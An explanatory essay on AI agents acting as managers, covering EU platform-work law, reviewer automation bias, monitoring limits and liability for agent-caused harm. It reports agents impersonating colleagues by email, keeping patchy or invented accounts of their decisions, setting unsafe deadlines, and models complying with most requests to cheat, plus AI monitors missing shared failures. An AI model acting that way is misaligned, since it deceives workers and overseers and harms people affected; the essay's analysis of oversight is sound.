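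The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments. A driver in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany passes its own law, whereas the GDPR already applies everywhere in the EU. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws. Under the directive's own terms, countries can't use it to justify reducing protection.

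Passing a law is also only a start. Spain introduced a law on delivery riders in 2021. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* found that one company made changes that did little to change its control over riders, and that a year later no penalties had been enforced against it. Everyone interviewed, including labour inspectors, knew about the problem. Fines started to put pressure on the company only later.

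Outside Europe, the UN's International Labour Organization has adopted a treaty on platform work, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. In California, a bill, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell workers about the software in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the notice rules were too broad, and lawmakers have since introduced successors. SB 7 would have applied to ordinary employers, so it would have covered Luna's shop in San Francisco.

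### What happens to the people who review?

Even a reviewer with legal authority may not use it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some of the students had an automated aid that was usually right. They missed about 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to point out, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of those events. Both groups had the same information on their gauges, but the students with the aid had stopped checking them carefully.

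A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct proposals in a row has the same reason to stop looking closely as a student in a laboratory. This is true even though someone who decides on dismissals has more at stake than the student, and reviewing a fraud case allows more time than reading a gauge.

Reviewers may also feel that they have to justify disagreeing with the software, as the recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues did. The bankers in the same study had lost more authority, because underwriting software approved or refused loans and they had to explain to customers decisions they hadn't made. The radiologists and other doctors kept the final say and used the software as a second opinion. The study included 16 people in three fields, so the differences could partly reflect the professions themselves. Still, an employer that wants real review should give its supervisors the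 final say and have them use the software as a second opinion.

The directive's ban on punishing reviewers helps, but overruling the software still takes extra paperwork. If disagreeing requires a page of reasons and agreeing takes one click, a tired reviewer will agree. An employer could fix that by requiring a written reason either way.

Managers themselves have doubts about these systems. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, including France, Germany and Japan. Many said the software improved their decisions. But managers also complained that it was unclear who was accountable, that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic and that it didn't protect workers' health well enough. A manager who can't follow the logic will find it hard to say where it went wrong. The survey recorded opinions,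 so it can't show how often managers catch mistakes.

Platforms could measure how well reviewers catch the software's mistakes, but the number of decisions they overturn is misleading. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 dismissals and reviewers overturn ten. The software may have made only ten mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, or it may have made 100, of which they missed 90. To tell the difference, a platform could mix in 50 cases that it knows to be wrong and see whether reviewers catch 45 of them or only five.

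### Is a café a platform?

The Platform Work Directive applies only to "digital labour platforms". To qualify, a business must provide its service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, provide it at a customer's request, organise paid work as an essential part of it, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The Stockholm café that Mona ran meets the last condition, but it sells coffee over a counter, not at a distance. It almost certainly isn't a platform, even though its management was more automated than Uber's.

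RentAHuman is a harder case. The directive covers work done in the EU wherever the company is based, so it could apply to the errands in Porto and Budapest. But its preamble excludes sites that merely advertise requests or display the people available. RentAHuman does more than that, since it holds payments in escrow and lets agents search for workers, though whoever posts the task usually chooses the worker. If a court did call it a platform, the duties would fall on the website rather than on the AI agent that picks the worker and judges the proof, because the agent acts for a customer and the directive mostly regulates platforms.

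The directive might still cover a deployer whose agent hired hundreds of people a week. Its preamble mentions services provided to the platform itself, which could describe a company that organises errands for its own use. The preamble also makes clear that a platform can't avoid its duties by having an outside firm run its software. If Uber replaced its matching system with another company's AI agent, the directive would apply as before.

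For a single shop, other European laws matter more. The GDPR applies to small businesses too, so if Mona had dismissed a barista without human involvement, the café could have been in the same position as Uber. The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers, and classes the use of AI for hiring, dismissal and monitoring as "high-risk". Employers must tell workers before using such a system, have someone with the necessary competence and authority oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

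None of this applied in San Francisco, but the lab's review of Luna's dismissal recommendation would probably have passed the Amsterdam test, because the lab's staff could have rejected it. But the lab itself had raised the subject of dismissal, so it was partly reviewing its own suggestion. Human review protects workers from an agent that dismisses people too readily, but it protects them much less when the employer wants somebody gone and the agent supplies the reasons.

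### Rules that change overnight

A platform with a scoring formula can easily comply with the directive's disclosure rule by telling riders, for example, that attendance counts for 60 percent of their ranking and work at busy times for 40 percent. An AI agent instead reads a handbook, some messages and perhaps a customer's complaint, and then writes a decision. The deployer can disclose the agent's instructions and what data it can access. But nobody can accurately say that the complaint counted for 30 percent, and if the worker asks the agent for a percentage, the answer may be made up.

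The requirement to announce changes in advance is even harder to meet when an agent can create a policy at any hour. One solution is to let a new rule take effect only once it appears in a document that workers can read. Luna's lateness policy would have met this condition, since it was in the staff handbook. If a policy existed only in an agent's private notes, a worker could challenge any penalty based on it. Publishing the rules would make them easier to game, as platforms have long argued, but employers have always had to tell staff what they can be dismissed for.

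The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to infer their state of health. The ban made sense for apps that might analyse a driver's voice for signs of stress, but read literally, it also covers ordinary messages to an AI boss. If a courier writes, "I'm exhausted and my back hurts, can I skip tonight?", the agent has to process this kind of information to give a decent answer. Courts may well read the ban more narrowly. If they don't, a platform could comply only by sending such messages to a person, which might not be bad for the courier.

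Workers also need to know that their boss is an AI for these rights to be much use. The directive would require a platform to tell applicants about automated recruitment before it begins, so a platform couldn't wait until asked, as Luna did. The AI Act more generally requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

A label that posters choose is nearly useless, as RentAHuman's early "human" labels showed. The site had information on how each task was submitted and could have displayed that instead. This information wouldn't prove that an AI was in charge, but it would give workers a reason to ask.

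### Who reads 600 messages a day?

Reviewing dismissals is feasible because there are few of them, but an agent's ordinary instructions are more numerous and therefore harder to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people have fewer opportunities to step in when an AI agent fails, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of oversight that "saturates" before humans can intervene.

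Suppose an agent manages 20 couriers and sends each of them 30 messages a shift. Reading all 600 at 30 seconds each would take five hours a day, so the deployer might as well hire a dispatcher. Checking a random 5 percent would take 15 minutes. But if three of the 600 messages are harmful each day, the sample has a 14 percent chance of including any of them on a given day. Finding the first one would take about a week on average, and by then the agent would have sent about 21 harmful messages.

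The person reading the messages also has to recognise the problem. "Can you be there by six?" is harmless unless the courier has been riding for ten hours. Random checks can reveal recurring problems but can't prevent a particular accident.

It would be better to review patterns in an agent's decisions. Under the directive's preamble, restricting an account includes limiting a worker's access to assignments, and workers should be able to get an explanation for a "set of decisions" or for the lack of a decision. An agent that stops offering somebody shifts has arguably restricted their account, even if it never sent a message saying so. A deployer could have ordinary code alert a person whenever a worker's hours fall by a third within two weeks. The threshold is arbitrary, but the alert would catch a slow dismissal that nobody would find by reading individual messages.

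Another AI could read all 600 messages for little money, as Andon Labs' monitoring models did. But it may miss the same problems the agent misses, particularly if both run on the same model, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did. It is more useful for choosing which messages a person should read than for replacing the person.

### Limits on what an agent may decide

The deployer can make some harmful decisions impossible, so they don't need a reviewer. The software that turns an AI model's output into actions can hold an action until somebody approves it. A rota system could block anyone from being scheduled for a seventh day in a row. That would have stopped Luna from letting an employee work every day in May, which no rule about dismissals would have caught.

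Limits written into an agent's instructions are less reliable than technical ones, as Mona showed by repeatedly sending emails in colleagues' names. Posing as a colleague would have been much harder if the agent could send email only from its own address with a fixed signature.

Fixed limits work badly when a case needs an exception. The Bologna court objected to Deliveroo's ranking because it made no allowance for strikes or illness, and an inflexible rota system could cause similar problems. Fixed limits therefore best suit things an agent should never do, such as offering less than the minimum wage or withholding pay for finished work. A person should make the decisions that need exceptions, which in practice means dismissals, refusals of sick leave and probably large cuts in hours. The agent can safely handle swapping two shifts when both workers agree.

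### Records and outside audits

Reviewing an agent's decisions later depends on what records the deployer has kept. The agent's own notes aren't enough, as Luna's patchy notes on lateness showed. A good log would store what the agent could see at the time, what it did and when, and the agent wouldn't be able to edit it. The agent's later explanations are much less useful because it may invent them.

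The deployer usually controls the log, but the directive gives platform workers two ways to access it. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material. Workers can also have the data from their own work, including ratings, sent directly to someone else, such as a union. A union that received this data automatically could repeat the British study of Uber drivers' pay every month.

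The directive's evaluations are weaker than outside audits because the platform carries them out itself, though with workers' representatives, who can bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. The evaluations take place every two years, which is not often enough for AI agents because a deployer can switch models at any time.

AI agents have one big advantage for auditors: their decisions can be rerun. A human manager can't decide the same case 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. An auditor could do many more runs than Andon Labs did and change one detail, such as whether the employee belongs to a union. If the agent recommends dismissal in 40 percent of runs without that detail and 60 percent with it, about 100 runs of each version would detect the difference four times out of five. The test costs little and doesn't require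 workers to prove what a manager was thinking.

Even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, a replay covers only cases that somebody thought to put to the agent, so it would miss a problem like Luna's failure to consider the lateness at all. Auditors would need to replay whole weeks of ordinary work as well as single decisions.

A café can't pay for this kind of testing on its own. But a regulator or union could test the few models that most agents run on, using a common set of cases, and publish the results, as Andon Labs has done on a small scale. Employers would still have to test the instructions they give their agents.

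## Who is answerable when an AI agent's instructions cause harm?

Uber used to maintain that its British drivers didn't work for it. Its contracts described the company as a technology provider and booking agent, and each ride as a deal between the driver and the passenger. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this account. The court's official summary, *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), explains that the drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed, which entitled them to the minimum wage and paid leave.

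The judges started from who controlled the work rather than from the written contracts. Employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and those people rarely get to write their contracts. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, and logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined too many rides. It used ratings to warn drivers and eventually remove them, and it stopped them from building up their own customers. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours.

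The victory was incomplete because, as Binns and colleagues point out, Uber still doesn't pay drivers for time spent waiting for a job. JURIST reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and that France's top court reversed its own position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app.

Much of Uber's control ran through software, so a deployer would have little success arguing that its AI agent, not the deployer, set the terms. Unlike Uber, the deployer could argue that nobody at the company wrote the rule in question. But the deployer, unlike the worker, can change the agent's instructions or switch the agent off.

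### Eight miles in 15 minutes

Suppose the owner of a print shop tells an AI agent to get a parcel to a customer as quickly and cheaply as possible. The agent finds a courier on an online marketplace and offers $25, payable only if the parcel arrives within 15 minutes of pick-up. The owner never sees this deadline. The trip is eight miles and the speed limit is 25 miles an hour throughout, so driving it legally takes at least 19 minutes. The courier speeds and injures a cyclist.

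The courier probably couldn't claim a worker's rights from the shop after one job. The agent set the price and the deadline, but the courier could have ignored the listing without penalty and may deliver for dozens of other people. British law excludes people from worker status when the supposed employer is really a customer of their own business. If the agent gave the same courier ten jobs a day and stopped offering them after a refusal, the shop would look much more like Uber. JURIST's commentary fairly argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee, although a customer can give exact instructions for a birthday cake without employing the baker.

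The courier's status also affects whether the cyclist can claim from the deployer. Under vicarious liability, employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that this doesn't cover true independent contractors (Redmond and Cross, 2020, *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*). The case concerned a doctor who carried out medical examinations for Barclays. According to Lewis Silkin's *Employer not liable for sexual assaults committed by independent contractor*, it counted in the bank's favour that he did most of his work for others, could refuse an examination and had his own insurance. The court also declined to align vicarious liability with "worker" status, so a deployer could owe a courier the minimum wage without being vicariously liable to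 the cyclist.

American juries have put substantial blame on companies that manage contractors by app. ABA Journal's *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts* describes a Georgia case in which a driver for one of Amazon's delivery contractors hit a boy. In 2024 the jury awarded $16.2 million and put 85 percent of the fault on Amazon, 10 percent on the driver and the contractor, and 5 percent on a neighbour who was meant to be watching the boy. The boy's lawyer argued that technology, such as an app that graded the driver's performance, can control a worker as much as a manager can. A lawyer who defends trucking companies replied that giving a cleaner instructions doesn't make you the cleaner's employer, and doubted that the verdict would set a precedent.

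Amazon has since accepted responsibility for a contractor's driver in at least one case. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) reports that the driver allegedly fell asleep at the wheel, and that Amazon denied responsibility until a week before the trial, leaving the jury to decide only the amount. Juries also held Uber liable for drivers' behaviour twice in early 2026. One awarded $8.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Finds Uber Liable for $8.5M in Rape Case* (2026). The other awarded $5,000, according to McAvoy's *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver’s creepy behavior* (2026), and Uber said it would appeal that verdict. But these companies manage large fleets every day, and a print shop that hires a stranger once has much less control.

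### Was the deadline itself careless?

The cyclist has a better claim against the shop if setting the deadline was negligent, because that claim doesn't depend on the courier's status. The cyclist would have to show that the owner had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury.

Domino's Pizza faced this kind of claim over its promise to deliver within 30 minutes. A woman injured in a 1989 collision with one of its drivers blamed the guarantee, and a jury awarded her nearly $79 million. Domino's dropped the guarantee within days (Los Angeles Times, *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*). The case is a weaker precedent than the award suggests, because the company later settled for "far less" and the woman and the driver had each testified that the other ran the red light (Deseret News, *Domino's OKs settlement with woman*). It still shows that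 a company can face serious legal risk over a deadline even when someone else was driving.

Some transport laws ban deadlines that drivers can meet only by speeding. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Schedules to conform with speed limits* (1968) forbids motor carriers to schedule such runs for commercial vehicles. Australia's law on heavy vehicles goes further, because it applies to anybody who makes a request or contract that would cause a driver to speed (NHVR's *Prohibited requests and contracts under the Heavy Vehicle National Law*). Big Rigs' *Don’t put drivers under pressure to perform* (2022) explains that the same section makes it an offence to ask a driver for something the person asking knows, "or ought reasonably to know", would have this effect. An owner who never read the agent's messages could still be guilty under that wording. The Australian law wouldn't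 protect the cyclist from a courier in an ordinary car, but a similar rule for all deliveries would fit the case almost exactly.

Without such a rule, the argument would be about what the owner should have foreseen. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, users of AI agents probably won't often be liable for negligence, because an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user couldn't predict, but this will probably change as the risks become common knowledge. Prediction seems less of a problem in the courier's case. The owner couldn't have predicted the exact message, but a rushed deadline is an unsurprising result of asking for a delivery "as quickly and cheaply as possible".

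The same paper mentions a disputed formula under which failing to prevent a harm is negligent if *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size and *B* is the burden of preventing it. Suppose impossible deadlines add a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that one of the shop's couriers will cause a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $100 a year. If checking deadlines against a map and accepting slower deliveries would cost the shop $60 a year, the formula makes it negligent not to do so.

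Replacing a human dispatcher with an AI agent could still make the owner harder to sue. If an employee had set the deadline, the shop would normally have been vicariously liable for the employee's negligence. An AI agent can't be negligent in law because it isn't a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes this view in a draft statement on English law, summarised in CMS's *UKJT consultation*, and expects claims between people who have no contract to rest mainly on negligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its own summary that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to AI. But the cyclist would probably need to prove that the owner personally was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent, which is harder than proving that a dispatcher set a bad deadline.

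### The developer, the marketplace and the courier

The model's developer is less directly involved in the accident, and could argue that it sold a general-purpose model and the owner supplied the goal. It could also try to show that its safety testing followed accepted professional practice, which is a defence to negligence in English law if the practice itself is logical. The cyclist's best reply would be internal test results showing that the developer knew its model set dangerous deadlines but did nothing about it. The cyclist might also have a product liability claim, but it is unsettled how well laws about defective goods apply to software. LexisNexis' *UK product liability* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the British rules in a review that covers AI.

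The marketplace also seems less answerable because it has little control over the work. Uber compared itself in court to hotel-booking websites, but the judges were not persuaded because Uber controlled its service so tightly. The comparison better fits a marketplace where workers advertise their own rates and customers set the deadlines. Such a marketplace could be more likely to be held responsible if it ranked couriers by speed or punished them for late deliveries.

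The courier is the easiest to hold responsible, because they chose to speed. A tight deadline doesn't excuse that, since they could have delivered the parcel late and lost $25. But a courier who needs that $25 probably can't pay for a serious injury, so a judgment against them may be worth very little to the cyclist.

If the shop refuses to pay, the courier also has to establish who the other party to the contract is. JURIST's commentary lists the agent's developer, the account holder and the platform as candidates when an AI agent offers the work. Under ordinary agency law, a person who authorises somebody to make deals on their behalf is bound by those deals. An AI agent isn't a legal agent in that sense, but treating it as the account holder's tool would lead to the same result. The account holder gave the agent access to money so that it could hire people, so it would be odd if they could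 accept the delivery and refuse to pay for it.

### What if nobody meets the conditions for blame?

A responsibility gap exists when harm is done and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that it is hard to blame them for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. In his view, society would then have to ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

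The gap is widest in criminal law, because most serious crimes require intent or something close to it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* starts from an old English case in which a man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder but the wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison. The law calls someone in her position an innocent agent and treats the person who used them as the one who committed the crime.

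An AI agent that splits a job into errands can use people in the same way without any guilty person behind them. In JURIST's example, somebody asks an agent to find out everything about another person's daily routine, and it pays separate workers to note when the target leaves a building and which car is parked outside. The workers, who see only their own errands, are probably innocent agents. If the person who gave the instruction was planning to stalk the target, that person is guilty. But if the instruction was lawful and the agent itself came up with a criminal way to carry it out, there may be nobody with the necessary intent. (A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty.)

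The paper assesses the criminal liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, one is a clear case of liability, ten depend on facts such as what the person knew, and nine are cases of no liability. These counts make the liability gap look bigger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which can't be guilty of anything under current law, and a scenario has no gap if even one person is guilty. The difficult scenarios are those in which the agent departs from a lawful instruction or nobody can identify the user.

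The paper points out that if the user can't be identified, the worker may be the only human the police can find, which gives the police a strong reason to look for a way to hold the worker responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and so protects the system.

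Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but so had the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

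The courier had more control than those operators, since anyone can see a speed limit, and so isn't blameless. But an investigation that looked only at the speeding would miss the deadline that made it likely, and the next courier would get the same deadline. An employee who clicks "approve" on an agent's decisions could also become a crumple zone if the employer makes them responsible for decisions they have no time to review.

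Elish chose a few famous accidents, which can show how workers end up with the blame but not how often. The Georgia verdict is a good counterexample, because the jury gave the driver and his employer only 10 percent of the fault. But Amazon was a defendant in that case, and a jury that couldn't find out who had deployed an AI agent would have only the driver to blame.

### People cheat more when they set a goal

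A deployer might also find it useful not to know how an agent gets its results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents for each roll as the number they reported. Somebody who always reported a six would earn 60 cents, instead of the 35 cents they would earn by reporting honestly.

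The researchers randomly assigned some people to report the rolls themselves and others to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

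A second experiment, which let people choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from dishonesty without having to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to write a rule they can see is cheating, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

The dial exaggerates the effect. It had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone choosing at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent observed. However, the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, so the effect is probably real even if 15 percent understates how many people were honest.

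People usually instruct AI agents in words, and the evidence on written instructions is less alarming. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a version about declaring income for tax, there was only a small difference. But a sentence such as "get it there as quickly and cheaply as possible" is more like the dial than a precise instruction, because it names a result and leaves out the method.

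Human and AI recipients differed far more in how often they complied than in the instructions they were given. People complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models complied with about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll experiment. These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All are now old, and some newer models are much more honest, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The most effective safeguard was a blunt, specific ban at the end of the user's instructions. The print shop's owner would have needed only a few seconds to add a ban on speeding.

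If the law holds deployers liable only for what they intended or knew about, it rewards them for giving the kind of instruction that produced the most cheating in these experiments. That is a good reason to base liability on what the agent did.

### Who should pay?

The least demanding reform is to require every agent that hires people to carry an identifier tied to its deployer. The cyclist and the courier would then at least know whom to sue. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman have no reliable way to tell who employs them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that punishing an identifier is pointless, because the user can start a new agent with a new one. This objection matters less if the identifier is meant to locate the deployer rather than punish the software. The more serious problem is that dishonest deployers would give false details, so marketplaces would have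 to verify those details.

A law could also require a named human employer for every worker an agent hires. The Andon Labs shop and café worked like this, so the workers there knew who owed them wages. For a $25 errand, though, employment paperwork could cost more than the job. A company might also pay someone with no money or authority to be the named employer, deliberately making that person a moral crumple zone. The requirement would work only if the named employer controlled the agent and could pay for the harm it caused.

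Strict liability would make the deployer pay for harm that the agent's instructions caused, whether or not the deployer was careless. This could give the print shop a reason to prevent impossible deadlines, which cause $100 of expected harm a year and cost $60 to prevent. If an injured person had to prove negligence and could do so only one time in five, the shop would expect to pay $20 and would save money by not preventing the deadlines. Under strict liability it would expect to pay the full $100, so it would spend the $60 to check them.

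The main objection to strict liability is that it also punishes careful people. An owner who had banned speeding, tested the agent and kept good records would still be liable if the agent set one bad deadline. This seems acceptable when the deployer profits from the agent and the cyclist had no say in its use. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also proposes strict liability for hired workers, though only for commonly known risks. That is much harder to defend, because the workers usually know less than anyone else about what the agent is doing.

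A small shop may be unable to pay $500,000, so strict liability would do little for the cyclist without compulsory insurance. Amazon already requires its delivery contractors to carry several kinds of insurance. But insurance can remove the incentive to be careful. If every shop pays the same premium, the print shop saves $60 by not checking its deadlines, and the insurer pays for the accidents. Insurers could charge less to shops that check, but they have little claims history for AI agents to base the discount on.

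The most radical proposal is to make AI agents legal persons, so that they could own money, sign contracts and be sued. Companies already have this status. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1986 that nothing in corporate law would stop computers from gradually taking over a company until no people were left in it. In a 2025 discussion paper, the UK Law Commission called legal personality for AI a "potentially radical option" for dealing with harms that no person is liable for (Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025)). It didn't recommend the change, and found that current systems aren't complex enough to warrant it (MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025)).

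One advantage the Law Commission listed for granting AI legal personality is that separating developers from liability could encourage innovation, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports. That separation is also the best argument against the idea, because deployers would welcome it too. If the print shop's agent were a legal person with $1,000 in its account, the cyclist could win a $500,000 judgment against it and collect only $1,000, while the owner kept the shop and started another agent.
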